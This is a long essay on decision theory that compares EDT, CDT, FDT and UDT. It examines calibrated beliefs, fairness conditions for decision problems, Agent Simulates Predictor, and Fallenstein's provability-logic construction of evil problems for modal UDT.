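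The referee could tell the EDT agent that its chance of having the lesion is 50% whether or not it smokes. The agent would then expect $501,000 from smoking and $500,000 from abstaining, so it would smoke, and what it had been told would still be true. The familiar verdict that EDT recommends abstaining therefore depends on a false correlation.

But if everybody smokes, there are no abstainers to make the claim about them true. A strict reading of observation calibration also requires the agent to give abstaining a probability of zero, and EDT cannot evaluate an action with probability zero. One of Demski's remedies is to assume that every agent has a trembling hand and occasionally takes each action by accident. If the accidents are independent of the lesion, half of the accidental abstainers will have it, which matches the agent's belief.

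Whether correcting false beliefs helps depends on what causes the accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. An EDT agent that believes it almost always takes $1 will treat taking $100 as a sign that a ray has hit it, and so expect a net loss of $900. It therefore takes $1, and its belief is true, since it takes $100 only when a ray hits it. An EDT agent that expects to take $100 will take it, and its belief is also true. The referee has no false belief to correct in either agent, but one gets $1 and the other gets $100. So EDT does not have a single score in this game, even among agents with true beliefs.

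A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100 whatever it expects itself to do. Yudkowsky and Soares also offer XOR blackmail, a better test of EDT than the smoking lesion. An agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two cases: if the house is sound and the agent will pay, or if the house has termites and the agent will not pay. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is proof that there are no termites. If a fraction t of houses have termites, EDT agents lose t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000 on average, and agents who refuse lose t × $1,000,000. EDT agents therefore lose more even though they know exactly how the letter works.

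### Problems that an agent cannot enter

Nobody can show a procedure making a mistake in a problem it can't be put into, so Demski usually counts it in a procedure's favour when a problem is miscalibrated for it. An EDT agent told that it is certain to take $1 when it could have had $100 takes the $1, and the forecast comes true. A CDT agent told the same thing takes the $100 and makes the forecast false. CDT therefore can't be put into this problem as described, which counts in its favour.

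Demski accepts that there are exceptions. With a perfect predictor, an agent that would take both boxes in Transparent Newcomb never sees a full large box. It therefore can't be accused of mishandling one, but it also loses out on a million dollars. An unlucky prior can do similar harm, because an agent that wrongly thinks an action would be catastrophic avoids it and never learns otherwise. Whether avoiding a situation is good for an agent depends on what it gets instead, so the referee still has to look at the scores.

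### Agents who do not know themselves

Defenders of EDT answer the smoking lesion problem with the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, a woman who knows how much she wants a cigarette already has all the evidence about the lesion that her choice could give her, so under EDT she should smoke.

In a passage that Demski discusses, the philosopher David Lewis grants that this defence works for a fully rational agent, if being fully rational includes knowing oneself. But Lewis wants a decision theory that we can also apply to partly rational agents, and use to judge whether their methods of deciding will steer them correctly. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, Schwarz similarly sees no good reason why a rational decision-maker must have full information about her desires.

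People also face decisions because of beliefs that may be false. Calvinists traditionally hold that God has already settled who will be saved, and that a godly life is a sign of being among them. Gallow notes in *Newcomb's Problem* that Calvinists regularly face a Newcomb-like decision because they believe this, even if their theology is wrong. If it is wrong, an adviser who requires true beliefs could not help them with that decision.

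Demski replies that nobody designs flaws into an agent on purpose. Agents that cannot inspect their own desires can still learn from experience how they behave, and he thinks this is enough for the tickle defence. He admits that assuming calibration is often unrealistic, since agents can be badly mistaken and Bayesian learning doesn't always correct them. But he would drop the assumption only if a guarantee about what the agent will learn replaced it.

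Lewis has a good case about advice, since people with false beliefs still have to act and one can ask what they should do. But such advice does not produce a score. Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that Nozick's original description of Newcomb's problem specifies only that "you" have enormous confidence in the predictor. It doesn't follow that one-boxers will get rich, because the confidence might be misplaced. To calculate anyone's winnings, a theorist has to stipulate that the agent's credences match the objective chances. Greene calls this an idealised experimental resolution of the problem, and compares testing a decision theory on an agent with false beliefs to expecting a flu treatment to cure patients who only think they have flu.

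A theorist may still have to choose which beliefs to make true. The smoker in Greene's version of the lesion problem believes that smoking is correlated with the lesion, and that neither her action nor her decision theory affects who gets it. Greene designs his test to make the causal belief true. A fixed share of people get the lesion, whatever theory they follow, so abstaining only deprives them of the pleasure of smoking.

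### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers who ask this assume that the predictor is reliable and that both sides know it, so their challenge already relies on true beliefs. Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978 that if somebody predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis agrees in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, arguing that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, since it was not there when they chose.

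Lewis also concludes that one-boxers don't have to accept this reply as a general truth. He imagines a predictor who convincingly announces that the million will go to people who make whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard. If one-boxing were irrational by that standard, the agent would expect a million from one-boxing, so EDT would recommend it. The same happens if two-boxing is the irrational choice. If neither were irrational, there would never be a million in the box, two-boxing would be worth $1,000 more, and one-boxing would be irrational after all. So the predictor cannot keep the promise. The million can go to people who choose irrationally by EDT's standard only "by surprise", while EDT agents have false beliefs about where the money is. A CDT agent, by contrast, can know all about Newcomb's problem and still expect to get $1,000.

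Lewis calls the result a standoff, and Bales agrees in *Richness and rationality* that the argument from riches does not settle whether CDT is adequate. The argument is also a problem for EDT. Greene notes that both CDT and EDT agents tend to end up poor in Transparent Newcomb, so followers of some other theory could use the argument against both. Brian Weatherson says that defenders of EDT cannot coherently use it, because EDT foreseeably does worse than certain versions of CDT in some games.

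### Acts and policies

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill thinks the phrase "utility achieved" is ambiguous. One can evaluate acts, characters, dispositions or decision procedures, and the best procedure may sometimes produce an act that is not the best available. MacAskill could not tell which of these FDT is meant to evaluate.

MacAskill's example is Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a bomb if the predictor expected the agent to take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It has left a note saying that it predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. FDT recommends Left, because an agent that would take Left after reading such a note almost never finds a bomb. MacAskill objects that the agent knows it will burn to death if it takes Left, and that an agent that knows the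 result of every action should choose the action with the best result.

Calibration does not resolve this dispute, because both sides can agree on all the probabilities. An agent that would take Left finds such a note once in a trillion trillion cases, and when it does, the note is true. The policy of taking Left saves $100 in almost every case and kills the agent in a tiny fraction of them, but the act of taking Left after reading the note is fatal.

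Greene describes the choice between the two evaluations as a choice of independent variable. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing wins if the experimenter varies the act and holds the boxes' contents fixed, while theories that recommend one-boxing win if the experimenter varies the theory and lets the predictor respond. MacAskill is willing to use both standards, so defecting can be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates.

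Demski resists the idea that these are simply answers to different questions. He thinks of an agent as a large collection of decisions that share a purpose and don't normally work against one another. If advice makes an agent wish in advance that it will later disobey that advice, it sets those decisions against each other. He considers testing a procedure by checking whether another would be better from the standpoint of at least one of the decision-points queried and worse from none. But he allows that an agent may care only about the world it turns out to be in, in which case the shared purpose could favour updating. He has not finished working this out.

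### Equal opportunities

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, accepts scoring agents by wealth only if they had the same opportunities to get rich. He illustrates this with a game in which an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people who seem to have blue eyes. A blue-eyed one-boxer gets far richer than a green-eyed two-boxer, but only because of eye colour. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans agents' brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. In his view, the one-boxers owe their wealth to that property, just as the blue-eyed player owes it to eye colour.

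He therefore designs a game in which a box holds a $6,000 cheque if a fair coin lands heads and a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000. A predictor, which we can assume is perfect, has predicted whether the agent will buy. It turns a light on if it predicted "free" and the box holds the cheque, and off if it predicted "buy" and the box holds the invoice. In the other two cases it tosses another coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

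Suppose an EDT agent sees that the light is on. If it buys, the predictor must have expected that, and then the light can be on only if the box holds the cheque, so the agent is sure to gain $3,000. If it takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is two thirds and the expected gain is about $2,667, so it buys. If the light is off, it is sure to lose $4,000 by taking the box for free and expects to lose about $3,667 by buying, so it still buys. Before looking, it expects to gain $1,000 from taking the box for free and to lose $2,000 from buying. It foresees that looking would make it buy, so it pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, finds the cheque half the time and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent also finds the cheque half the time, but it looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it sees and gains $1,000 on average.

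In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed defends EDT against this example by arguing that Wells has not described a decision problem in which the claim is true. He says the example could describe any of four problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. He also gives a case in which CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents but end up worse off. Elsewhere Ahmed argues against the excuse that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. He compares it with Frankfurt cases, in which someone acts of his own accord while another person stands ready to force him if he wavers. On the usual reading, the person who acts is responsible although he could not have done otherwise. Ahmed argues that people who accept this reading cannot also use the two-boxers' excuse.

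### Same beliefs or true beliefs?

Wells uses "circumstances" to mean how the things an agent cares about depend causally on its present actions. They do not include the agent's beliefs. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Erica has a stricter standard, on which two people make the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. She can therefore boast of being richer than Chloe without envying Fred, who saw a million dollars in a transparent box, left $1,000 behind and ended up richer than she did in that game. By her standard, Fred was making a different choice because he had different evidence.

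Chloe wants to equalise opportunities instead. She suggests asking how each option would do over a long run in which the million is there as often as an agent would expect, given what the agent chooses. With a 90% reliable predictor the average winnings are:

| | Long run of a one-boxer | Long run of a two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

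Erica compares her $900,000 with Chloe's $101,000. Chloe compares the two options within one column, where taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. By Chloe's method, both choices are wrong in a game with two doors, where an 80% reliable predictor leaves $100 behind whichever door it expects the player not to choose. Someone who always picks black averages $20 but would have averaged $80 by picking white, and someone who always picks white would have gained as much by picking black. Chloe eventually settles on another theory and judges choices by the wealth they create over the long run, not by the wealth people end up with.

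Erica and Chloe both calculate these long runs from an agent's own probabilities. By the doubting agent's probabilities, two-boxing yields $1,000 more, so neither Erica nor Chloe could call its choice irrational. By Erica's standard, the $979,000 gap between it and the trusting agent isn't evidence against either agent, because they did not face the same choice. The decision rule therefore isn't blamed for a bad prior, but no comparison of winnings could show that one prior is worse than another. If "same circumstances" covers only the predictor and the boxes, as it does for Wells, the two agents face the same circumstances, and the gap can count against the doubting agent's beliefs.

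Demski requires each agent's beliefs to be true, but agents with true beliefs can still disagree. Against a 99% accurate predictor, an EDT agent that knows it will one-box should be 99% confident that the opaque box is full, and a CDT agent that knows it will two-box should be 1% confident. If the referee gave both agents a credence of 0.5, both would be wrong. In Newcomb's problem, the referee can avoid this error by giving both agents the same conditional belief, that the prediction has a 99% chance of matching whatever they choose.

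That response isn't available in Wells's game, because both agents' beliefs are true. The EDT agent believes that it will buy the box if it looks at the light, and the CDT agent believes that it will take the box for free if it looks. By Erica's standard they make different choices from the start, so Wells cannot compare their winnings. Demski's standard allows the comparison if the problem is calibrated for both agents. The referee would then have to tell each agent something different about what happens after it looks, because the truth depends on which theory the agent follows.

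## Is a test fair if it reacts to what the agent believes?

By the usual standard, which Yudkowsky and Soares use, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. Without the second condition, anyone could design a game that a particular theory is bound to win. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. It does badly in most problems, but it would win a game in which a mind reader rewards the agents who follow it and punishes everyone else, and that win would not be evidence that the rule is good.

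Yudkowsky gives a simpler pair of cases in *Fair problem class*. An offer of $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair, because it doesn't matter why an agent chooses X. The offer is unfair if the $10 goes only to agents who choose X because X comes before Y in the alphabet, and not to those who choose X to get the money. By this standard Newcomb's problem is fair, since the predictor rewards every agent who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons.

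### The extensional condition

Let D(A) be the average payoff when program A fills the slot in decision problem D, and let A(s) be the action that A returns in situation s. The problem is extensional if, for any two programs A and B,

if A(s) = B(s) for every situation s that comes up in D, then D(A) = D(B).

A situation "comes up" here even if only a predictor asks about it and the agent never reaches it.

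Against the 99% accurate predictor, an EDT agent with p = 0.9, an EDT agent with p = 0.6 and a machine that always takes one box all average $990,000, as the extensional condition requires. Suppose the predictor instead fills the opaque box only for agents whose credence p is above 0.8. The agent with p = 0.9 then gets $1,000,000 and the agent with p = 0.6 gets nothing, although both take one box. The condition rules out this predictor because the predictor reacts directly to the agent's belief.

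The condition doesn't specify what a situation includes. If beliefs are input, s includes the credence that the problem supplies, so the trusting agent and the doubting agent are the same procedure in two situations. If beliefs are code, s includes only the boxes and what the agent has heard about them. The two agents are then different players, because they return different actions for the same s. Newcomb's problem is extensional either way, but the $979,000 gap is a difference between players only if beliefs are code.

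Yudkowsky and Soares are stricter in one respect, because they count only behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They would call it unfair if a mind reader gave $1,000,000 to agents who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even though the payment would depend only on behaviour. They also mention a game that punishes anyone who acts as their FDT agent would. This game is extensional, but it still seems unfair to FDT.

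### Blue eyes

Fairness is harder to define when there are other players, because an opponent is part of the environment and may be prejudiced. The LessWrong user orthonormal has attempted a definition that covers this case. Under it, Newcomb's problem should be fair, with or without a 1% random error, but a version should be unfair if the predictor fills the box for people who consciously endorse one-boxing, even if they will misread the instructions and take both boxes.

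The proposal has four parts:

- A fair environment is a function F(x₁, …, x_N) = [X₁, …, X_N] that turns the players' actions into payoffs, possibly with some randomness. It uses no other information about the players.
- An agent takes in a fair environment and a list of the players, including itself, and returns a probability for each of its available actions.
- A fair agent is one whose strategy depends only on the subjective probabilities it assigns to outcomes in a finite number of fair environments. These can include games other than the one it is playing, with extra players, provided that the extra players are fair agents.
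- A fair problem is a fair environment with one designated player, in which all the other players are fair agents.

The third part excludes agents such as BlueEyedBot, which cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only with blue-eyed players who will cooperate in return. It plays separately against two opponents that have the same code but different eye colours. Each opponent cooperates if it expects the other player to cooperate, and otherwise defects. BlueEyedBot and the blue-eyed opponent cooperate and get 2 each. The green-eyed opponent expects BlueEyedBot to defect, so both defect and get 1 each. BlueEyedBot isn't a fair agent because its strategy depends on eye colour itself and not just on what it expects to happen.

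MetaBlueEyedBot never looks at its opponent's eyes. It cooperates only with players who would cooperate with BlueEyedBot. Only the blue-eyed opponent would, so it again gets 2 and the green-eyed opponent gets 1. This game satisfies the extensional condition because the two opponents behave differently towards BlueEyedBot. It fails orthonormal's definition because MetaBlueEyedBot relies on a game with an extra player, and that game isn't fair.

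PrudentBot's move also depends on what its opponent would do in another game. It cooperates with players who will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. This lets it exploit players who cooperate with everyone. DefectBot is a fair agent, so orthonormal wants to count a game against PrudentBot as fair. But such a game depends on more than the behaviour "in the dilemma at hand", which is all that Yudkowsky and Soares allow.

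The definition is circular because it defines fair agents in terms of fair agents. One could avoid this by ranking agents by how many environments they can reason about and letting each agent consider only extra players of lower rank. But orthonormal worries that this would exclude some interesting agents and isn't sure that the requirement on extra players stops every version of MetaBlueEyedBot.

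The definition has a bigger gap, which orthonormal admits. It doesn't specify where the probabilities come from, so you can "cheat by writing BlueEyedBot into your probability estimator". For example, an agent we can call the pessimist cooperates if it thinks its opponent will probably cooperate and defects otherwise. Its estimator works normally for blue-eyed opponents but always gives green-eyed ones zero probability of cooperating. The pessimist makes the same moves as BlueEyedBot against every opponent, yet it qualifies as a fair agent because its strategy depends only on its probabilities for the outcome of the game. MetaBlueEyedBot can then qualify too, by checking how its opponents would treat the pessimist instead of BlueEyedBot.

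Requiring true beliefs doesn't necessarily exclude the pessimist. The green-eyed opponent expects the pessimist to defect, so it defects, as the pessimist believed it would. The belief would be false only if the pessimist met a green-eyed player who cooperated anyway.

If beliefs are part of the code, BlueEyedBot and the pessimist are the same player written in two ways, and it makes little sense to call only one of them fair. If beliefs are input, the pessimist has an acceptable rule and a bad estimator, which a referee could replace. But to tell the two programs apart, the referee has to read their code and decide which lines are the estimator. So this definition of a fair agent depends on how the agent decides, and a fair problem isn't supposed to depend on that.

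Programs that act only on what they can prove about one another's moves avoid this difficulty, and orthonormal describes them as fair by construction. They have no estimator in which somebody could hide a prejudice. For agents that use probabilities, someone would have to decide which estimators are acceptable, which means judging the agents' beliefs.

### Paying for a credence and offering a bet

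Under the extensional condition, a game can be unfair just because it reacts to agents' beliefs. Suppose, in an example none of these writers gives, that a referee pays $10 to every agent whose credence in rain tomorrow is above 0.6. One agent has a credence of 0.7 and another has 0.5, and neither has to do anything. They behave in the same way but get different payoffs, so the game is unfair.

Suppose the referee can't read credences and instead offers each agent a ticket for $60 that pays $100 if it rains. An agent that wants only money and has credence c in rain expects to gain 100c − 60 dollars by buying. The agent with c = 0.7 expects to gain $10 and buys, while the agent with c = 0.5 expects to lose $10 and declines. If it rains in nine out of ten such cases, buyers make $30 on average and the others make nothing. Two agents that make the same choice get the same payoff, so this game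 is extensional, but it divides the agents at a credence of 0.6, as the unfair game did.

The referee can also openly add a bonus of b dollars for buying. An agent then buys if its credence is above (60 − b)/100, so a $5 bonus lowers the threshold to 0.55. Every agent above that threshold collects $5 because of its credence, and none of them has a false belief about the rules. If the bonus is more than $60, everyone buys and the choice no longer depends on credence. By offering one-dollar tickets at every price from 1 to 99 cents, the referee could work out an agent's credence to within about 0.01. A contest that asks agents to announce probabilities and scores their accuracy, like Dai's urn, elicits the credence in a single step.

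Newcomb's problem works like one of these bets, with the dividing line at a predictor accuracy of 0.5005. An extensional test can therefore depend heavily on what an agent believes, as long as the belief affects the result through an action. The condition excludes only tests that treat agents differently because of beliefs that don't change what they do in the test.

Even that depends on which situations count. If the condition allowed a problem to depend on what an agent would do in any situation, every credence that affects some possible bet would count as behaviour. The referee who paid $10 for a credence above 0.6 could then say that the money was for being willing to buy the ticket. We can call that payment unfair only if we count just the situations that come up in the problem, and a referee can always add another situation to the problem.

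Yudkowsky and Soares defend their standard by arguing that even if agents have no say in which decision procedure they implement, it doesn't follow that they have no say in which action they output. But an EDT agent with a credence of 0.5 in rain declines the ticket because of both its rule and its credence, and it didn't choose its credence any more than it chose its rule. If agents should not lose money because of things they didn't choose, the bet is as unfair as the payment for a credence. If it is instead fair to hold agents responsible for their outputs, it is also fair to hold them responsible for the beliefs that helped produce those outputs.

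The condition is still defensible as a rule for designing tests. In an extensional game, a designer who knows which actions do well can write any program that takes them, without imitating anyone's reasons. But the condition can't settle whether the doubting agent's prior was to blame for its loss.

### When the agent can out-compute the predictor

In *Agent Simulates Predictor* (ASP), a version of Newcomb's problem due to Gary Drescher, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent's program, but it has a general understanding of how the agent decides. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists the main posts on the problem, including a 2011 post by Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it).

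Suppose the agent uses UDT and learns the prediction by simulating the predictor in full. It then no longer regards the prediction as depending on its choice, and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor can't follow the simulation in detail, but it can work out that the agent will take both boxes whatever the simulation shows. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A very simple agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000.

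In Slepnev's formal model, the agent searches through all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The predictor searches only through short proofs, but it uses ZFC, a stronger set of axioms that can prove that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true. The agent gets $1,000. If the agent and predictor swap axioms and limits on proof length, the agent can prove that the prediction will match its action, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. In both versions, the agent chooses the same way, by looking for a proof that some action leads to the best payoff.

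In the losing version, the agent's axioms don't even prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. Arguably, an agent with no reason to trust the predictor is right to take both boxes. If so, it resembles the doubting agent, and a referee who treats beliefs as input should have given it better axioms.

ASP also conflicts with the extensional condition, which is easiest to see in a variant called the limited predictor problem. The predictor runs the agent's program for N steps and, if the program hasn't finished by then, predicts that the agent will take both boxes. A program that returns "one box" after N − 1 steps gets $1,000,000, and a program that returns "one box" after N + 1 steps gets nothing. Counting running time as part of what the agent does restores the condition, since the payoff then depends only on the answer and the time it took.

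But running time depends on what the agent already believes. Suppose N is a huge number with no pattern in its digits. Writing N takes about log₂ N binary digits, and any proof about the problem has to include N. There are about N strings of that length, so an agent that tries every string in order needs more than N steps to find the proof. By then the predictor has given up and left the box empty, and one-boxing no longer pays. An agent that starts with the belief that one-boxing pays a million can answer at once, which makes the belief true. Two agents can therefore follow the same rule and get different payoffs because one already believes what the other has to prove.

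Chris Leong asked in 2019 whether ASP is fair. He is inclined to call Newcomb's problem fair because its predictor responds only to the decision. In ASP the algorithm also matters, because the predictor may mispredict algorithms that are too complex for it. Leong roughly defines fair problems as a class in which a single algorithm could get the best possible result every time, and he suspects that agents that do well in ASP will do badly on other problems. He thinks it is useful to define such classes even though real life is often unfair. He thinks one such class led to CDT and another to timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT.

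Wei Dai calls a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real problem, and he thinks ASP does. His example is a bargaining game in which a human and a UDT agent that can simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human doesn't know exactly how UDT works, but she knows that it predicts well, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since any higher number would get it nothing. The agent gets $1 and the human gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

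Dai sees no reason to define a class of problems that excludes ASP, because ASP doesn't look impossible to solve. He would rather look for the theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems agents will actually face. He suggests that if one theory does well in ASP and another does well elsewhere, a third could first work out which kind of problem it faces and then use the appropriate theory. But the predictor would have to be able to follow that first step. If the agent simulates the predictor to classify the problem, it runs into the original difficulty again.

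ASP is arguably fair even by a standard close to the usual one. The predictor looks inside the agent to find out what the agent will do. As in the original problem, a simple agent gets the million if it always one-boxes but not if it always two-boxes.

Slepnev nevertheless agrees with Leong that ASP doesn't seem fair in spirit. He has defined three classes of fair problem for UDT, which he regards as basically equivalent. The first is single-player games that can be drawn as a tree of choices and chance events. The second is programs with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops, as in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The third is formulas in provability logic, which describes what a system of axioms can prove about its own proofs. ASP doesn't translate into any of them. Slepnev has found no such class for programs without oracles,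 and he leaves open whether a better one exists.

Abram Demski's *Coherent Care* defines a decision problem in a way that would exclude ASP as Drescher described it, because Drescher's predictor relies on knowing how the agent reasons and not just on querying it. Years earlier, however, Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposed a way to win a version of ASP using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs.

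Demski's agent first runs the inductor for a short time and uses these early beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy determines how it uses the later beliefs. When it chooses the policy, it doesn't yet know the prediction, so it can still see that a policy of one-boxing would lead to a full box. If the first stage is short enough, the predictor can simulate it and respond to the policy the agent chose. The agent then sticks to one-boxing, even though it later learns exactly what the predictor did. If the predictor fills the box for any agent that is at least 95% likely to one-box, the agent can one-box with a probability just above 95% and average about $1,000,050.

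Demski's agent wins because it chooses a policy using its early beliefs. It has to choose after those beliefs have become reasonably sensible but before it learns the prediction. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because he has no principle for finding the right moment. If the agent chooses earlier, it can win against weaker predictors, but it also has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

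## Can one program do well in every environment built from its own code?

An extensional problem pays the same to any two agents that act the same way. The LessWrong user drnickbone argued that no program does at least as well as every other program in all such problems, because a designer who knows a program can build a problem from it in which a simple rival does better.

The argument began with timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT. In drnickbone's version of Newcomb's problem, every player faces the same boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. Before anyone plays, the predictor simulates a TDT agent in the same game and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The predictor tells the player all this, but not what the simulated agent did.

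A TDT agent reasons that one calculation produces both its choice and the simulated agent's. It takes only the opaque box, the simulated agent does the same, and it gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent can follow that reasoning and conclude that the opaque box is full. Because its choice has no connection with the simulation, it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If the transparent box held almost $1,000,000, the CDT agent would get almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

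Randomising doesn't solve the problem. A second game has ten numbered boxes, and the player may take one. The predictor works out which box a TDT agent is least likely to take and puts $1,000,000 there, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie. A TDT agent does best by picking each box with equal probability. The money is then in box 1, and the agent finds it one time in ten. A CDT agent works this out and gets the money by taking box 1.

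A slightly altered copy of TDT might do better than TDT in the first game. If it saw no link between its choice and the simulated agent's, it would take both boxes and earn an extra $1,000. By contrast, when two FDT agents disagreed about rain, failing to see such a link left both worse off in the Prisoner's Dilemma. drnickbone noted this advantage, but also that variants that can tell themselves apart so easily would cooperate only with exact clones, and that each would still lose in a game built from its own code.

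### A logic of proofs

The argument left some things vague, including what counts as a decision theory and whether a game can contain a simulation of someone playing that game. Benja Fallenstein made it precise using provability logic, a tool for studying what a theory of arithmetic can express about its own proofs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*).

The logic adds one symbol, □, to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The formula □X means that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves X. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove ¬□⊥ unless PA is inconsistent. According to *A primer on provability logic*, a formula is a theorem of the logic exactly when PA proves every sentence made by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic. A computer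 can always determine whether a formula is a theorem, though long formulas may take a very long time.

Sentences in this logic can refer to themselves. Suppose we want a sentence p that is equivalent to some formula containing p. If every p in the formula is inside a box, such a sentence exists, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. For example, a sentence equivalent to "PA does not prove this sentence" is equivalent to ¬□⊥. This fixed-point theorem lets a game refer to an agent that is reasoning about the game.

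Fallenstein represents an agent as a list of sentences, one for each available action, and requires the logic to prove that exactly one of them is true. A universe is a similar list for the possible outcomes, which we can rank from best to worst. A *modal decision problem* is a universe with a slot for an agent, and a *modal decision theory* is an agent with a slot for a universe. The theory may mention the universe only inside boxes, the symbols for provability. It can look for proofs about the universe but can't run it, because if the agent and the universe ran each other, neither would finish. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that every pairing of a theory with a problem has exactly one action and one outcome.

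### Building an evil problem

Let T be any modal decision theory that chooses between two actions. To build what Fallenstein calls its "evil" problem:

1. Write a comparison F(a, b) that yields the best outcome if a and b are different actions and the second-best if they are the same.
2. Work out what T does in the universe F(b, b), where T's own action fills both places. The fixed-point theorem guarantees an answer. Call it b.
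3. Keep that b fixed, and let the problem be P(a) = F(a, b), where a is the action of whoever is playing.

When T plays, its action fills the slot and the universe is F(b, b), the one in step 2. T therefore does b and gets the second-best outcome. A program that always does the other action without reasoning gets the best outcome.

The problem is extensional because b is now a fixed part of it, and the player's action appears only in a simple comparison with b. Two agents that do the same thing must get the same outcome, and provability logic can prove this. Fallenstein calls such problems provably extensional.

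We can follow the steps with modal UDT, Vladimir Slepnev's version of UDT in this logic. It works like the proof search that Soares and Fallenstein describe, going from the best outcome down and using PA as its axioms. If it finds no proofs, it takes a default action, the first on its list.

In modal UDT's own evil problem, its action is compared with itself, so PA proves that the outcome will be second-best. PA could prove that an action leads to the best outcome only by proving that the agent won't take that action, which can't happen when a program searches for proofs about itself. Modal UDT therefore finds no proof for the best outcome, moves on to the second-best, finds a proof for the first action and takes it. A program that always takes the second action does better.

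### Does the rival just know more?

Paul, a commenter on Fallenstein's proof, objected that drnickbone's CDT agent has to think for longer than the TDT or UDT agent it beats, because it has to work out what the simulated agent does. A UDT agent that was told the CDT agent's decision could do equally well. On this view, the CDT agent does better because it knows something the other agent doesn't, and the game doesn't show that it is wiser.

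But the rival doesn't need any information, because a program that always takes the second action wins without computing anything. Whoever chose that program may have thought hard first. That would be a reason to credit the designer, but it doesn't change how the two programs score.

A hint doesn't help the UDT agent for long either. A designer can simulate a UDT agent that has already heard that the CDT agent takes both boxes, and make the probability of filling the opaque box equal to the probability that this simulated agent takes one box. Paul noticed this and withdrew the suggestion. He also hoped that an agent might escape by randomising where the universe couldn't observe the result, but that fails in the ten-box game too, because the predictor needs only the agent's probabilities.

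Paul's objection is right about any single game. Once a designer has committed to a game, a UDT agent that knows enough about it will do as well as the rival. Fallenstein proved a theorem to this effect.

### The right axioms for each problem

For every provably extensional problem, there is a finite set of true axioms such that modal UDT, searching for proofs from PA plus those axioms, gets the best outcome available to any agent. Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had earlier worked out a version for proofs of limited length.

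The proof relies on the fact that each action in an extensional problem leads to one outcome. One can therefore write a table of actions and their outcomes and add it to PA as an axiom. The agent can then prove that the best action leads to the best available outcome. It can't stop earlier at a proof that some action leads to a better outcome, because true axioms prove only true statements and no such action exists.

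Adding the table amounts to giving the agent the answers. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a more informative result, which Paul had suggested. In a provably extensional problem, modal UDT will do at least as well as any rival theory if modal UDT's axioms are strong enough to prove what the rival does and what it gets.

According to a comment on that proof, Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found a further simplification that removes the need for axioms about particular problems. Let PA+1 be PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For each provably extensional problem, modal UDT performs optimally if it uses PA+n for a large enough n.

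Modal UDT's own evil problem shows what these axioms add. PA can't prove which action the original agent takes, because it can't prove that the agent's search for the best outcome fails. PA+1 can't either, but PA+2 can. An agent that uses PA+2 therefore proves that the second action leads to the best outcome, and takes that action.

This stronger agent has an evil problem of its own, where it takes the first action by the same reasoning as before and gets the second-best outcome. Both evil problems give the second-best outcome for the first action and the best for the second. The agent with PA+2 gets the best outcome in the weaker agent's problem but not in its own, because it can work out what the weaker agent does but not what it does itself.

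The order of the two quantifiers matters here:

- For every provably extensional problem, there is an n such that modal UDT with PA+n is optimal. (True.)
- There is an n such that modal UDT with PA+n is optimal in every provably extensional problem. (False.)

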